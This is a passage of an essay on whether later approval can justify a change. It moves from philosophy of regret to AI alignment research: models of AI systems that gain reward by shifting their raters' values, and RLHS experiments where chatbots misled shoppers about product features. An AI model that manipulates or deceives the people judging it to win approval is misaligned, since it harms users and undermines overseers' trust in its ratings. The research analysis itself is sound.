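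Howard gives a simpler example, in which a parent takes a child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the parent had no business gambling with the fund. Likewise, people can be pleased with what a government built and still object to how it was built.

### From love to atrocity

Wallace's more disturbing claim concerns how far back this inability to regret extends. He calls the process the affirmation dynamic. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer on balance that it happened, firmly enough that one would not undo it if one could. "All-in regret" is the opposite attitude, so nobody can hold both toward the same thing at once. The argument runs as follows:

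1. Loving someone involves affirming their existence, taking into account everything it involved.
2. Affirming resembles intending, and anyone who intends an end is committed to the means it requires.
3. Some past event was necessary for the loved person to exist.
4. Love therefore commits us to affirming that event.

In *Replies*, Wallace uses "necessary" in a limited sense that depends on what would realistically have happened without the event, given how the world was at the time. The young mother could perhaps have had the same child later if someone had frozen the embryo, but nobody was going to do that.

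The conclusion applies to events far worse than a teenage pregnancy. In *Can We Intend the Past?*, Na'aman (2017) writes that neither he nor most of the people he loves would have existed without the Holocaust. For Karen Jones, such events include the Irish famine and the wars over Maori land in New Zealand. Wallace adds the "bourgeois predicament", in which people who devote their lives to expensive pursuits, such as philosophy at a rich university, are committed to affirming the injustices that made those pursuits possible.

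Wallace is not defending atrocities, which he says "cannot possibly be regarded as worthy of being affirmed". He calls his conclusion a modest form of nihilism, because our deepest attachments commit us to attitudes that make no sense. Charles Trevelyan expected posterity to be grateful for the Irish famine. Wallace's theory implies that some people today can't wholeheartedly wish the famine away, because they love descendants of people who emigrated because of it. But on the same theory, this doesn't justify Trevelyan's policy.

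### People who would not otherwise exist

These examples rely on a point Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived at another time, somebody else would have been born. Lenman (2016), in *La Révolution est un bloc?*, applies this to the two world wars. The wars changed where millions of young adults lived, whom they met and when they had children. Without them, most people now alive in Europe would probably never have existed.

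This leads to the non-identity problem. The fourteen-year-old's son can't complain that she should have waited for his sake, because if she had waited, he would never have been born. Similarly, if we ruin the environment and thereby change who is born, our descendants may have hard lives without being worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lenman thinks we would plausibly still have done something wrong. If so, the fact that later people have no complaint does not show that nobody acted wrongly.

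Their gladness to exist is no better as evidence. Almost everyone the Levada Center surveyed about Stalin in 2019 was born after collectivization began, so most probably owe their existence partly to the upheavals of his rule. If Russia had taken a gentler course, different people would be alive, and they would presumably be just as glad to be alive. We should expect later generations to be glad they exist whether or not the catastrophe was justified, so the ratio is again about 1.

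The effect is much weaker for survivors who were already alive when the disaster struck. An adult who lived through Hurricane Katrina would have existed without it and can compare life before and after. That person's approval may still have other faults.

People who owe their existence to an event don't automatically approve of it, either. Many Russians in the 2019 survey refused to call the suffering under Stalin justified. They may not have thought about how their grandparents met; Wallace says that people seldom think clearly about what made their attachments possible. Or they may have thought about it without feeling that it committed them to anything, as several of his critics would expect.

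Condemning a catastrophe need not insult the people born because of it, though some people fear that it does. Harman discusses a parallel argument by some deaf adults, who are glad that nobody cured them as babies and conclude that nobody should cure deafness in any baby. They feel that choosing a cure would mean wishing that they themselves were different. Harman replies that we can value deaf adults as they are and still choose to cure a baby whose life deafness has not yet shaped. In the same way, someone can value the people born because of a war and still want to prevent the next one.

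### Being glad of a result and deploring its cause

Lenman imagines learning that someone has been selling heroin to his teenage son. He storms out of the house to confront the dealer, and moments later a gas leak blows the house up, so the dealer has saved his life. Lenman is glad to be alive but still deplores what the dealer did, because he can coherently wish that something else had got him out of the house. He thinks the same reasoning applies to the young mother, who can wish that some technique had let her have the same child once she was an adult.

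Wallace agrees that such wishes make sense, but he thinks they leave a harder question unanswered. If the mother accepts that the child would not have existed if she had waited, would she rather have waited? He expects her to say no.

Na'aman rejects the comparison between regret and intention, on which the whole argument depends, because people can't intend what they believe to be impossible, and changing the past is impossible. Wallace would reply that regret is only like a conditional intention to undo something if one could. Na'aman answers that an intention with an impossible condition commits a person to nothing. I can "intend" to run naked through the street if two and two make five, but I will never have to do it. Regret is closer to a wish, and wishing for an end does not commit anyone to the means.

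People can also wish that something had not happened without wishing for a particular alternative. Someone who gets food poisoning from a burger may wish they had not eaten it without wishing they had ordered anything else. Na'aman wishes with all his heart that the Holocaust had not happened, but he denies that this commits him to preferring a history without his friends. It may be that no possible history satisfies all our wishes about the past, but he sees no problem with that because nobody is choosing a history.

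Thomas Nagel proposed a compromise, a "statute of limitations" under which affirmation extends only so far into the past. Wallace finds any cut-off arbitrary, and Niko Kolodny supports him with the principle about ends and means. If Na'aman is right, no cut-off is needed, because affirmation does not extend into the past at all.

Karen Jones asks what we would lose if we stopped affirming things in this way. She argues that love gives her reason to take joy in a person's existence but does not require her to view the whole history behind that person the same way. The people she loves could hardly complain that condemning the famine showed she cared too little about them. Wallace replies by asking whether we really want lovers who would prefer, on balance, that the conditions for our existence had never existed.

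That question has some emotional force, but it doesn't establish much about atrocities. Wallace concedes in his replies to the symposium that he has no argument that a more detached attitude is incoherent. He relies mainly on nearly everyone who discusses the young mother agreeing that she can't regret having her child. But they are agreeing about a parent's own decision, and it isn't clear that people would say the same about a genocide three generations back.

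The two sides disagree less about regret than they seem to. Wallace accepts that Gauguin can be deeply sorry for his family and wish that he could have become a painter without deserting them. He claims only that Gauguin can't wish he had stayed, given the circumstances as they were. So even on Wallace's view, a person who can't wish an event away can still mourn it, call it wrong and try to make amends. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticized his book for neglecting the possibility of making amends, pointing out that people who work to repair an old injustice are not trying to change the past.

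### If later approval never counted

Ignoring the verdict of anyone whom an event has changed would let the values people held beforehand decide everything, and those values may have been bad. In April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a Swiss canton, voted again to keep women out of cantonal elections. Switzerland's highest court overruled them that November. Someone who dismissed all later approval as a product of the change would have to let the men who voted in April decide whether women should vote in the canton.

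Earlier values are not inherently more neutral than later ones, because upbringing and past events shaped them too. As Howard observes, all our values have some causal history. If that disqualified people from judging, nobody could judge anything.

Howard also thinks Harman's list of defeaters excludes too much. It would prevent parents from appealing to a child's later gratitude for any decision that helps form the child's character, including piano lessons and camping trips as well as surgery. Harman applies her view to an adult considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. The recruit is a little lazy and likes to challenge authority, but enlisting would make them tough and respectful, and they would then value those traits. On her account, this prediction is no reason to enlist. That seems right, but the recruit's present fondness for laziness isn't much of a reason to stay out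 either.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave later approval a more positive role. He described parental authority as a wager that children will eventually recognize that the restrictions placed on them were wise, and he called this later recognition future-oriented consent. Much of education depends on such wagers, because a child can't yet appreciate what reading or music will offer.

Many cases of moral progress did not depend on later approval, although moral progress often looks like a successful bet on it. Enslaved people objected to slavery while it existed, and Swiss women campaigned for the vote for decades. A person could have recognized abolition and women's suffrage as improvements by listening to them. People harmed by the Irish famine and Soviet collectivization also objected at the time, but they objected to the change itself, and many of them died from it. Later approval deserves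 more trust when it agrees with the judgment of the people who had the most to lose than when it replaces that judgment.

This rule of thumb doesn't settle every case, because people sometimes come to accept an arrangement that harms them. Some women, for example, opposed votes for women. If nobody had ever complained, people might have had to live under a new arrangement before they could see what was wrong with the old one. Designers of AI systems face the same dilemma when they decide whether a system should serve the preferences people had before using it or the ones they have afterwards.

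### Tests for a legitimate change of values

A reasonable position therefore has to distinguish changes in values that make people better judges from changes that only make them approve of the outcome. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling them apart.

**Information.** The simplest test is whether people would still approve if they knew the relevant facts. It rules out approval that depends on propaganda, such as praise for Stalin from someone who has never heard of the famine. John Stuart Mill went further and trusted the preferences of people who had experienced both alternatives. His test gives survivors' judgments more weight than their grandchildren's. But living through the second alternative may have changed how the survivors see the first. The young mother also passes any test of information, because she knows what she gave up.

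**Absence of manipulation.** John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon a philosophical belief and then approve of the treatment. According to Howard, this approval seems worthless because the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but can explain that gladness only by pointing to the treatment. Williams later proposed a similar rule for politics, that people's acceptance of a government's justification doesn't count if the government's coercive power produced that acceptance.

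Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. The treatment may have led the patient to values that the patient can now defend with independent reasons, much as schooling does. Parents also shape their children without asking them. But a thorough enough treatment could supply the reasons along with the approval, so an outsider would have to judge whether the reasons were any good.

Even without deliberate manipulation, a lack of alternatives can produce approval. The journalist A. J. Liebling told a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his son's legs to make him walk comically. Howard analyses the case using Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which holds that people who lose options may unconsciously come to want whatever is left. The father could foresee that his son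 would be glad, but he could not tell whether this would be real enthusiasm for clowning or a way of coping. He could recognize this uncertainty even if he thought clowning the best profession in the world. The same difficulty arises with peasants who praised the collective farm after losing their land.

**Freedom to dissent.** Mill also argued that we can rely on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. This test casts doubt on Russian approval of Stalin, since some people may express approval out of caution. The test is useful where critics have been silenced, but much less so where people have sincerely come to approve, like the old clown who blessed his father on television when he was free to curse him.

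**Approval from several possible futures.** Howard argues that later approval tells us little until we ask how people would feel if the decision had gone the other way. Under this method, we ask only whether they would reasonably be glad of each choice or regret it, not how strongly they would approve in each future. The case of Mary's fifth child shows how misleading it can be to compare the strength of approval.

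| Choice | If made | If not made | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Work |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only coping | Glad | Leave his legs alone |
| Refusing an implant for a deaf baby | Glad | Glad | Decide on other grounds |
| Sending Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Decide on other grounds |

Milo, the bored hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His case and the deaf baby's show that judging a choice by later attitudes often gives no answer. Howard does not conclude from this that both choices are equally good. The decision then has to depend on something else, such as the child's welfare.

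Under this test, the patient's future approval does not justify the psychiatrist's treatment in Rawls's example, because the patient would be glad of the treatment if it were given and glad to have been left alone if it were not. Likewise, later generations would be glad to exist whether or not a catastrophe had happened, so the catastrophe has to be judged by the deaths it caused and the milder policies that were available.

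The test could still recommend the wrong choice if there are reasonable aversions, which would be the reverse of love. An experience might be so dreadful that someone could reasonably regret it, and would reasonably have been glad to avoid it, even though choosing it was right. Harman raises this possibility but leaves open whether such cases exist.

A more practical danger is that whoever makes the decision may also control how bad the alternative is. If a government starves every village that refuses to join a collective farm, villagers who join will be glad they did and villagers who refuse will regret it. The comparison then favours joining only because the government made refusal unbearable. It has to include a future in which nobody makes the threat.

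Nobody can interview the people who would have lived if a real catastrophe had not happened. The nearest substitute is to compare groups that share a past but have since lived under different governments. The split between Russian and Ukrainian opinion of Stalin after 2012 is one example. The 1930s had not changed in the meantime, so most of the gap must come from what happened to the people judging Stalin.

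## Formal models of an AI that can change its judges

In a mathematical model, unlike in real life, researchers can compare the actual history with its alternative, because the modeller writes down both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and asked which of a person's successive sets of values an AI system should serve when the system's own actions can change those values.

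### A reward that depends on the judge

Researchers usually describe trial-and-error training as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

1. The states the world can be in.
2. The actions open to the AI.
3. A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.
4. A reward function, which gives every step a score.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function that assigns the score stays the same throughout, as if the person behind it never changed their mind.

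Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person moves from cognitive state θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

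Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which can score any step, including one the person experienced in a different state. For example, a person can score a pizza order while placing it and again the next day while dieting, and the two scores may differ. R_θ is whatever the best available technique would learn from the person's feedback in that state, including their biases and passing moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a person's single "true" reward function, if one exists.

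Sometimes a single policy is best by every set of values the person could come to hold. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and whoever sets the training goal has to choose which of those values count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing him the theories once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. The scores for each step are as follows.

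| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | −100 | +10 |
| By Bob's altered values | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- **Initial values:** −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
- **Values at each moment:** −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, because Bob is still himself at the first exposure and has changed by the second.
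- **Final values:** +100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

If the AI does nothing for three steps, Bob never changes and the total is +30 by all three methods. Training on his initial values therefore favours leaving him alone, while the other two methods favour converting him.

When each step is scored by Bob's values at that moment, converting him yields 100H − 200 over a horizon of H steps and inaction yields 10H, so conversion scores higher whenever the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where the change is permanent and the outcome of each action is certain. If the changed person's long-run average score can exceed the best average available without the change, then every best-scoring policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

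Conversion would still score higher from the thirteenth step even if the original Bob hated becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that the first exposure lost 1,000 points instead of 100. Carroll and colleagues consider letting Bob's objection grow with the length of the interaction, so that it always outweighs the later approval. The altered Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and each would keep raising his scores to outweigh the other's.

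Scoring each step by the person's values at that step can even favour a change that both versions of the person oppose. In another example, inaction scores 5 points and influence 0 under the original values, and they score 25 and 20 under the altered values. Both versions of the person therefore prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet three steps of inaction earn only 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because both actions score higher under the altered values.

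A similar problem affects an AI that learns its goal while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process riggable if the AI can push it toward a goal it prefers. In the paper's running example, a child asks their parents for career advice. If the child knows what each parent will say and can choose whom to ask, the child learns little from the answer about which career is best. A riggable learner can follow a policy that is certain to lower its reward under every goal it is considering. The safest kind of learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends only on facts outside the AI's control. People who live with an AI's effects for years can hardly give judgments that are outside its control.

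### Why final values give the AI the freest hand

Scoring by final values is the formal counterpart of later approval. It is attractive because people often understand an experience better once it is over. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could also change the preferences behind that judgment.

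In Bob's case, the AI loses 100 points for his first objection if outcomes are scored by his values at each moment. If they are scored by his final values, that objection isn't counted, so conversion scores higher even when there is only one step, at +100 against +10.

Howard's test is to consider how people would feel about each possible future. It can't settle whether to convert Bob, because he would approve of whichever history he got. Under final-value scoring, the gap between +300 and +30 still counts as a reason to convert him. This is the same mistake as deciding whether Mary should have a fifth child by comparing how glad she would be in each case.

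An AI can also exploit final values by timing when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Under final values, the best policy is to push him into poetry and stop at the last step, so that he recovers his old ambition and approves of a period he hated while living through it.

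Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to this kind of scoring. A rater reads a whole response before judging it, so the response has already had a chance to flatter the rater, sound authoritative or hide a flaw. The comparison depends on several simplifications:

- Each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one time, counts as a separate step that can shift the rater's opinion. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of changing preferences.
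- Every rater begins each response in the same cognitive state, as if the previous response had left no trace.
- The same experience changes different raters in the same way, and training covers enough of the states they might be in.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply instead of a token, standard RLHF looks more like training with a very short horizon. It would look more like training on final values if users gave a single rating at the end of a long conversation. The incentive in RLHF is to influence whoever gives the ratings, and that person may be a contractor who never uses the finished system.

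### An incentive is not yet behaviour

In this model, a training goal creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy makes the person's values develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. The definition includes side effects, so the AI doesn't have to intend the influence. Given the scores and the way Bob's values change, simple arithmetic proves that the incentive exists in his case.

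The arithmetic doesn't prove that a real system would convert him. Training usually finds a good policy, not the best one, and the system may never try the actions that change people. A strategy that takes fifty steps can't appear during training with a horizon of ten. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the modeller knows every reachable set of values and how one leads to another, which no developer does. They defend this assumption by saying that if the problem persists with perfect knowledge, better measurement won't remove it.

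Clickbait and flattery by chatbots have been cited as real behaviour that fits a model of an AI that can change its judges. They are weak support for the model because both have other possible explanations. A chatbot might flatter people, for example, because the text it learned from is full of flattery. The examples show that particular training goals can fail, but not how often they do.

### Choosing a different judge

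Carroll and colleagues compared eight training goals and found that each either allows harmful influence in some cases or forbids nearly everything. The table shows the best policy under six of them for Bob, who starts with his original values, and for Derek.

| What scores the AI's actions | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Rewards creating people who are easy to please |
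| Final values | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial values | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Locks in old values |
| Values he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Gives no credit for improving on them |
| Current values, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Misses delayed harm |
| Every reachable set of values, compared with inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

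**Initial values.** Judging outcomes by people's initial values seems to remove the AI's reason to change those values, but it also stops the AI from respecting a change of mind. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the best policy keeps him one, and converts him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will probably ask to stay as the AI has kept him. Derek's case shows that the AI may even change people to satisfy their initial values. A life in poetry scores highly by his ambition, whatever he feels once he is living it.

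**Values without the AI.** A developer could instead use the values a person would have developed if the AI had not existed. This allows for ordinary growth, but the AI must then serve those values even where a good teacher or therapist would have improved them. Nobody observes the alternative history, which is the same difficulty economists face with Stalin's Russia. For a system that recommends articles, it isn't even clear what doing nothing would mean. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

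They also tried scoring by the values held at the time while forbidding any departure from the natural course. In most of their examples, inaction was then the only acceptable policy.

An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to accept a worse result now to get a more approving judge later. But it may still influence people when the benefit is immediate. Clickbait, for example, gets the click before it damages the reader's trust, so a system needs a longer horizon to account for the damage. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to build up an addictive habit, which a system looking one step ahead would have no reason to do.

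A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers think. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. It looks only one step ahead, but it learned to make these predictions from sessions in which earlier versions of the system also chose the later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that if the site keeps retraining on new sessions, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that long-horizon training would have produced. Real sites may not reach that policy because their predictions are poor and their users keep changing.

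**Agreement among all reachable values.** The most cautious goal permits a policy π only if every set of values the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no alternative has a higher expected score by some values without having a lower one by others. This extends Pettigrew's proposal that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial.

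The rule works when a person's possible selves share a preference. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. Bob's possible selves share no such preference. Over three steps, conversion scores −300 and inaction +30 under his original values, while under his altered values they score +300 and −300, so the rule permits only inaction.

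The rule is stricter than it looks, because any values the AI could lead a person to adopt can rule out an action. If a chatbot could turn someone into a fanatic, the fanatic's standards would limit what it may do for that person today, even if it never tried to change them. Inaction always passes, however much harm it allows, because the rule only rejects actions that score worse than inaction.

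### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. By her tired values, a nudge scores −100 and inaction scores +10, while by her energetic values a nudge scores +100 and inaction scores −100.

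Many people would nevertheless want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. If those intuitions are right, a formula that uses only the scores and the transition rule will get at least one case wrong, because it has to treat the two alike. Diana's later thanks to her trainer and Bob's to the AI that converted him are also identical as evidence until someone looks at what changed each of them.

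A more detailed model might include the facts that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers can't expect to list everything that matters morally for a system that talks to people about their hobbies, travel plans and politics. This is a good argument against relying on one formula everywhere, but it is less convincing as an argument against adding a few facts that matter in many cases, such as whether the influence worked by deceiving the person.

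### Later approval as a limit instead of a goal

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran add some of that information in *Constructive Alignment* and use final values differently. Their AI maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints. One constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person can be when looking back.

Turning later approval into a constraint is an improvement, because a policy gains nothing from approval beyond the required level. Bob would be content with either history, so both satisfy the constraint, and the +300 no longer counts in favour of converting him.

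The incentive to change people's minds returns when they would reject a plan that otherwise scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI estimates a person's well-being at 10 under a plan they would endorse and at 50 under one they would reject. The second plan fails the constraint unless the AI also changes the person's mind. If it can do so easily, the best permitted policy is to carry out the second plan and change the person's mind. The AI can also influence the estimate of well-being, since it comes from the person's behaviour, feedback and language.

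Two of the other constraints are meant to prevent this. The first, bounded influence, compares the person's values under the AI's policy with their values under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under the AI's policy, average θ_t under the baseline)

Here d measures distance. The constraint caps Δ at every step to limit how fast the AI can change someone, and caps the sum of Δ over all steps to limit the total change. The second constraint, epistemic integrity, forbids the AI from increasing the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.

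Together, the two constraints handle Bob's case well. If his original values count as 0, his altered values as 1 and inaction as the baseline, a single exposure makes Δ equal to 1, so any cap below 1 rules it out. If the theories are false, epistemic integrity rules it out too. Epistemic integrity also distinguishes Bob from Diana, since a nudge to exercise need not mislead her. The scores in Carroll and colleagues' example can't show this difference because they combine beliefs and preferences into one number.

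The limits are less effective against other kinds of influence. Bounded influence compares averages, so an AI could make half its users more extreme in one direction and half in the other without moving the average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a related weakness, in which a learning process that the AI can't push in its preferred direction on average may still allow some manipulation. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the whole range of outcomes, which would catch such manipulation.

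The limits could also miss slow change. If developers reset the baseline each year to a person's current values, those values may change a lot over a decade without the AI ever exceeding its yearly limit. Many changes also involve no factual error. Harman's young mother knows what she gave up, and her verdict changes because she loves her child.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves the distance measure, the caps and the baseline open. The baseline might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing the AI with no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. So a developer can use the constraints to limit how much approval an AI manufactures and how quickly, but not to determine whether the remaining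 approval is deserved.

They also propose that when an AI is unsure what people value, it should preserve those people's future options. This may matter most for catastrophes, because it counts against irreversible harm without waiting for anyone's later judgment of the outcome. But they describe the proposal only in words and give no formula for how much benefit an AI should forgo to keep those options open.

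### When the judge is a whole society

Both models follow one person who is still there at the end to give a verdict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could instead stand for the combined preferences of a society. Those preferences can change without anyone changing their mind, because people die, leave or are born.

Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 oppose a dam and 40 support it. If the dam drives away 30 of the opponents, support in the town rises from 40% to 57%. An AI scored by a majority vote of the final population would get credit for building the dam, partly because it had removed people who objected. Limits on changing individual minds would not prevent this, since nobody's mind has changed.

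Counting the original 100 residents wherever they now live would close that loophole if they were all still alive. For those who had died, the town would have to rely on what they said beforehand, which brings back the problem of locking in old values. The town would also have to decide how much weight to give people born after the dam was built.

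## Experiments on training AI with human feedback

In the formal models, an AI scored on later approval can gain by changing the person who gives it. But experiments have found that later ratings can be far more reliable than early ones. The strongest evidence comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping chatbots in two ways and asked customers to rate them before and after learning what they had bought.

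### Rating the purchase instead of the conversation

In ordinary RLHF, people who rate advice usually have to guess how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that this guess is the weak point, because the advice itself can influence it. A chatbot that promises a great television gets a good rating for as long as the customer believes the promise. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), postpones the rating:

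1. The chatbot advises a customer.
2. Another AI model simulates what the customer then buys and whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. An evaluator who knows this outcome rates the advice.
4. Training makes highly rated advice more likely.

The consequences are simulated, so no customer has to buy a bad television. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

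The researchers scored the real value of each purchase, which they called true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had it, while the details for option B ($1,010) did not mention resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, which scores 1. Buying A would have scored 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

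In tests with simulated customers, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true utility was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half consulted a chatbot trained by ordinary RLHF and half one trained by RLHS. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

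| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the ratings people gave on the spot would not have known that one chatbot was misleading them. This is good evidence against distrusting hindsight in general.

Outcome bias is also a minor concern here. The chatbots could see the product details, so a bad purchase usually meant bad advice rather than bad luck. In Baron and Hershey's heart operation case, by contrast, the patient could die even if the decision to operate was sound. Training averages over thousands of outcomes, which reduces the effect of luck, but it can't penalize a risk that never leads to harm in the training data.

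### Why fixed requirements matter

The chatbots were small language models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. An AI judge supplied the ratings used in training. When compared with people's choices in ten scenarios, its choices matched the majority's every time, which is encouraging but based on a small sample.

A more important limitation is that the researchers assigned each buyer a fixed requirement that anyone could check against the product details. A chatbot could mislead a buyer about whether a television had 8K resolution, but it could not change the standard for judging the television.

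The mathematical argument for RLHS relies on the same assumption. It treats a person's preferences as fixed and asks how far a comparison between two AI policies can go wrong if the evaluator sees only N steps of their consequences. The error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. If γ is 0.9, the maximum error is 9 times the range of rewards when N is 0, but less than 0.05 times that range when N is 50. Waiting long enough can therefore make the evaluator's error arbitrarily small.

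In the models of Carroll and colleagues, the person's preferences can change, and waiting gives the AI more time to change them. The two results are compatible because a later rating is a better measure of how well an outcome meets a fixed standard, but is also more exposed to influence if the standard can change. Anyone can check graduation rates in New Orleans years later, as with the television's resolution, but the standard people use to value the old schools' ties to the community can change.

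Even with a fixed requirement, RLHS did not always produce honest advice. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A, which scores 770 / 950, or 0.81. Such a customer finds that A's racks adjust, is satisfied, and never learns that B's do too. Liang and colleagues traced the failure to the training, in which the evaluator saw only the outcome of the actual purchase. They also tried revealing everything about all the options, which is easy in a simulation but seldom possible in real life.

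### How firm the ratings are

A rating is a poor target for training if the rater might easily have given a different one, no matter when they gave it. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from choice blindness research. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. They objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. One participant had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

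The 91% figure probably overstates how confused the raters were. In 21% of the cases people defended the content of the swapped answer. In 35% they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and in 36% their reasons were too vague to match either. They also could not see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons. The experiment suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, which could make them easy to shift. Wu cites earlier research in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of the labels used in training are wrong, because in ordinary RLHF the software records a preference when the person makes it and nobody swaps it afterwards.

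Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by reversing some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

The standard accuracy test gave much less warning. It counts how often the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell as follows:

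| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy holds up because the test doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the better answer falls from 73% to 62%, but the pair still counts as correct. A developer could easily miss moderate damage this way, though it could hardly miss a fall of 17 points.

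Wu also found that errors on close calls changed the smaller model's preferences more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% for reversing the pairs with the largest gaps. This is a concern because people seem least consistent about close calls.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people sometimes change their answer to the same moral question. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how many dependent children they had, how much they used to drink and how many years of life they would gain. Participants took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time,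 and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

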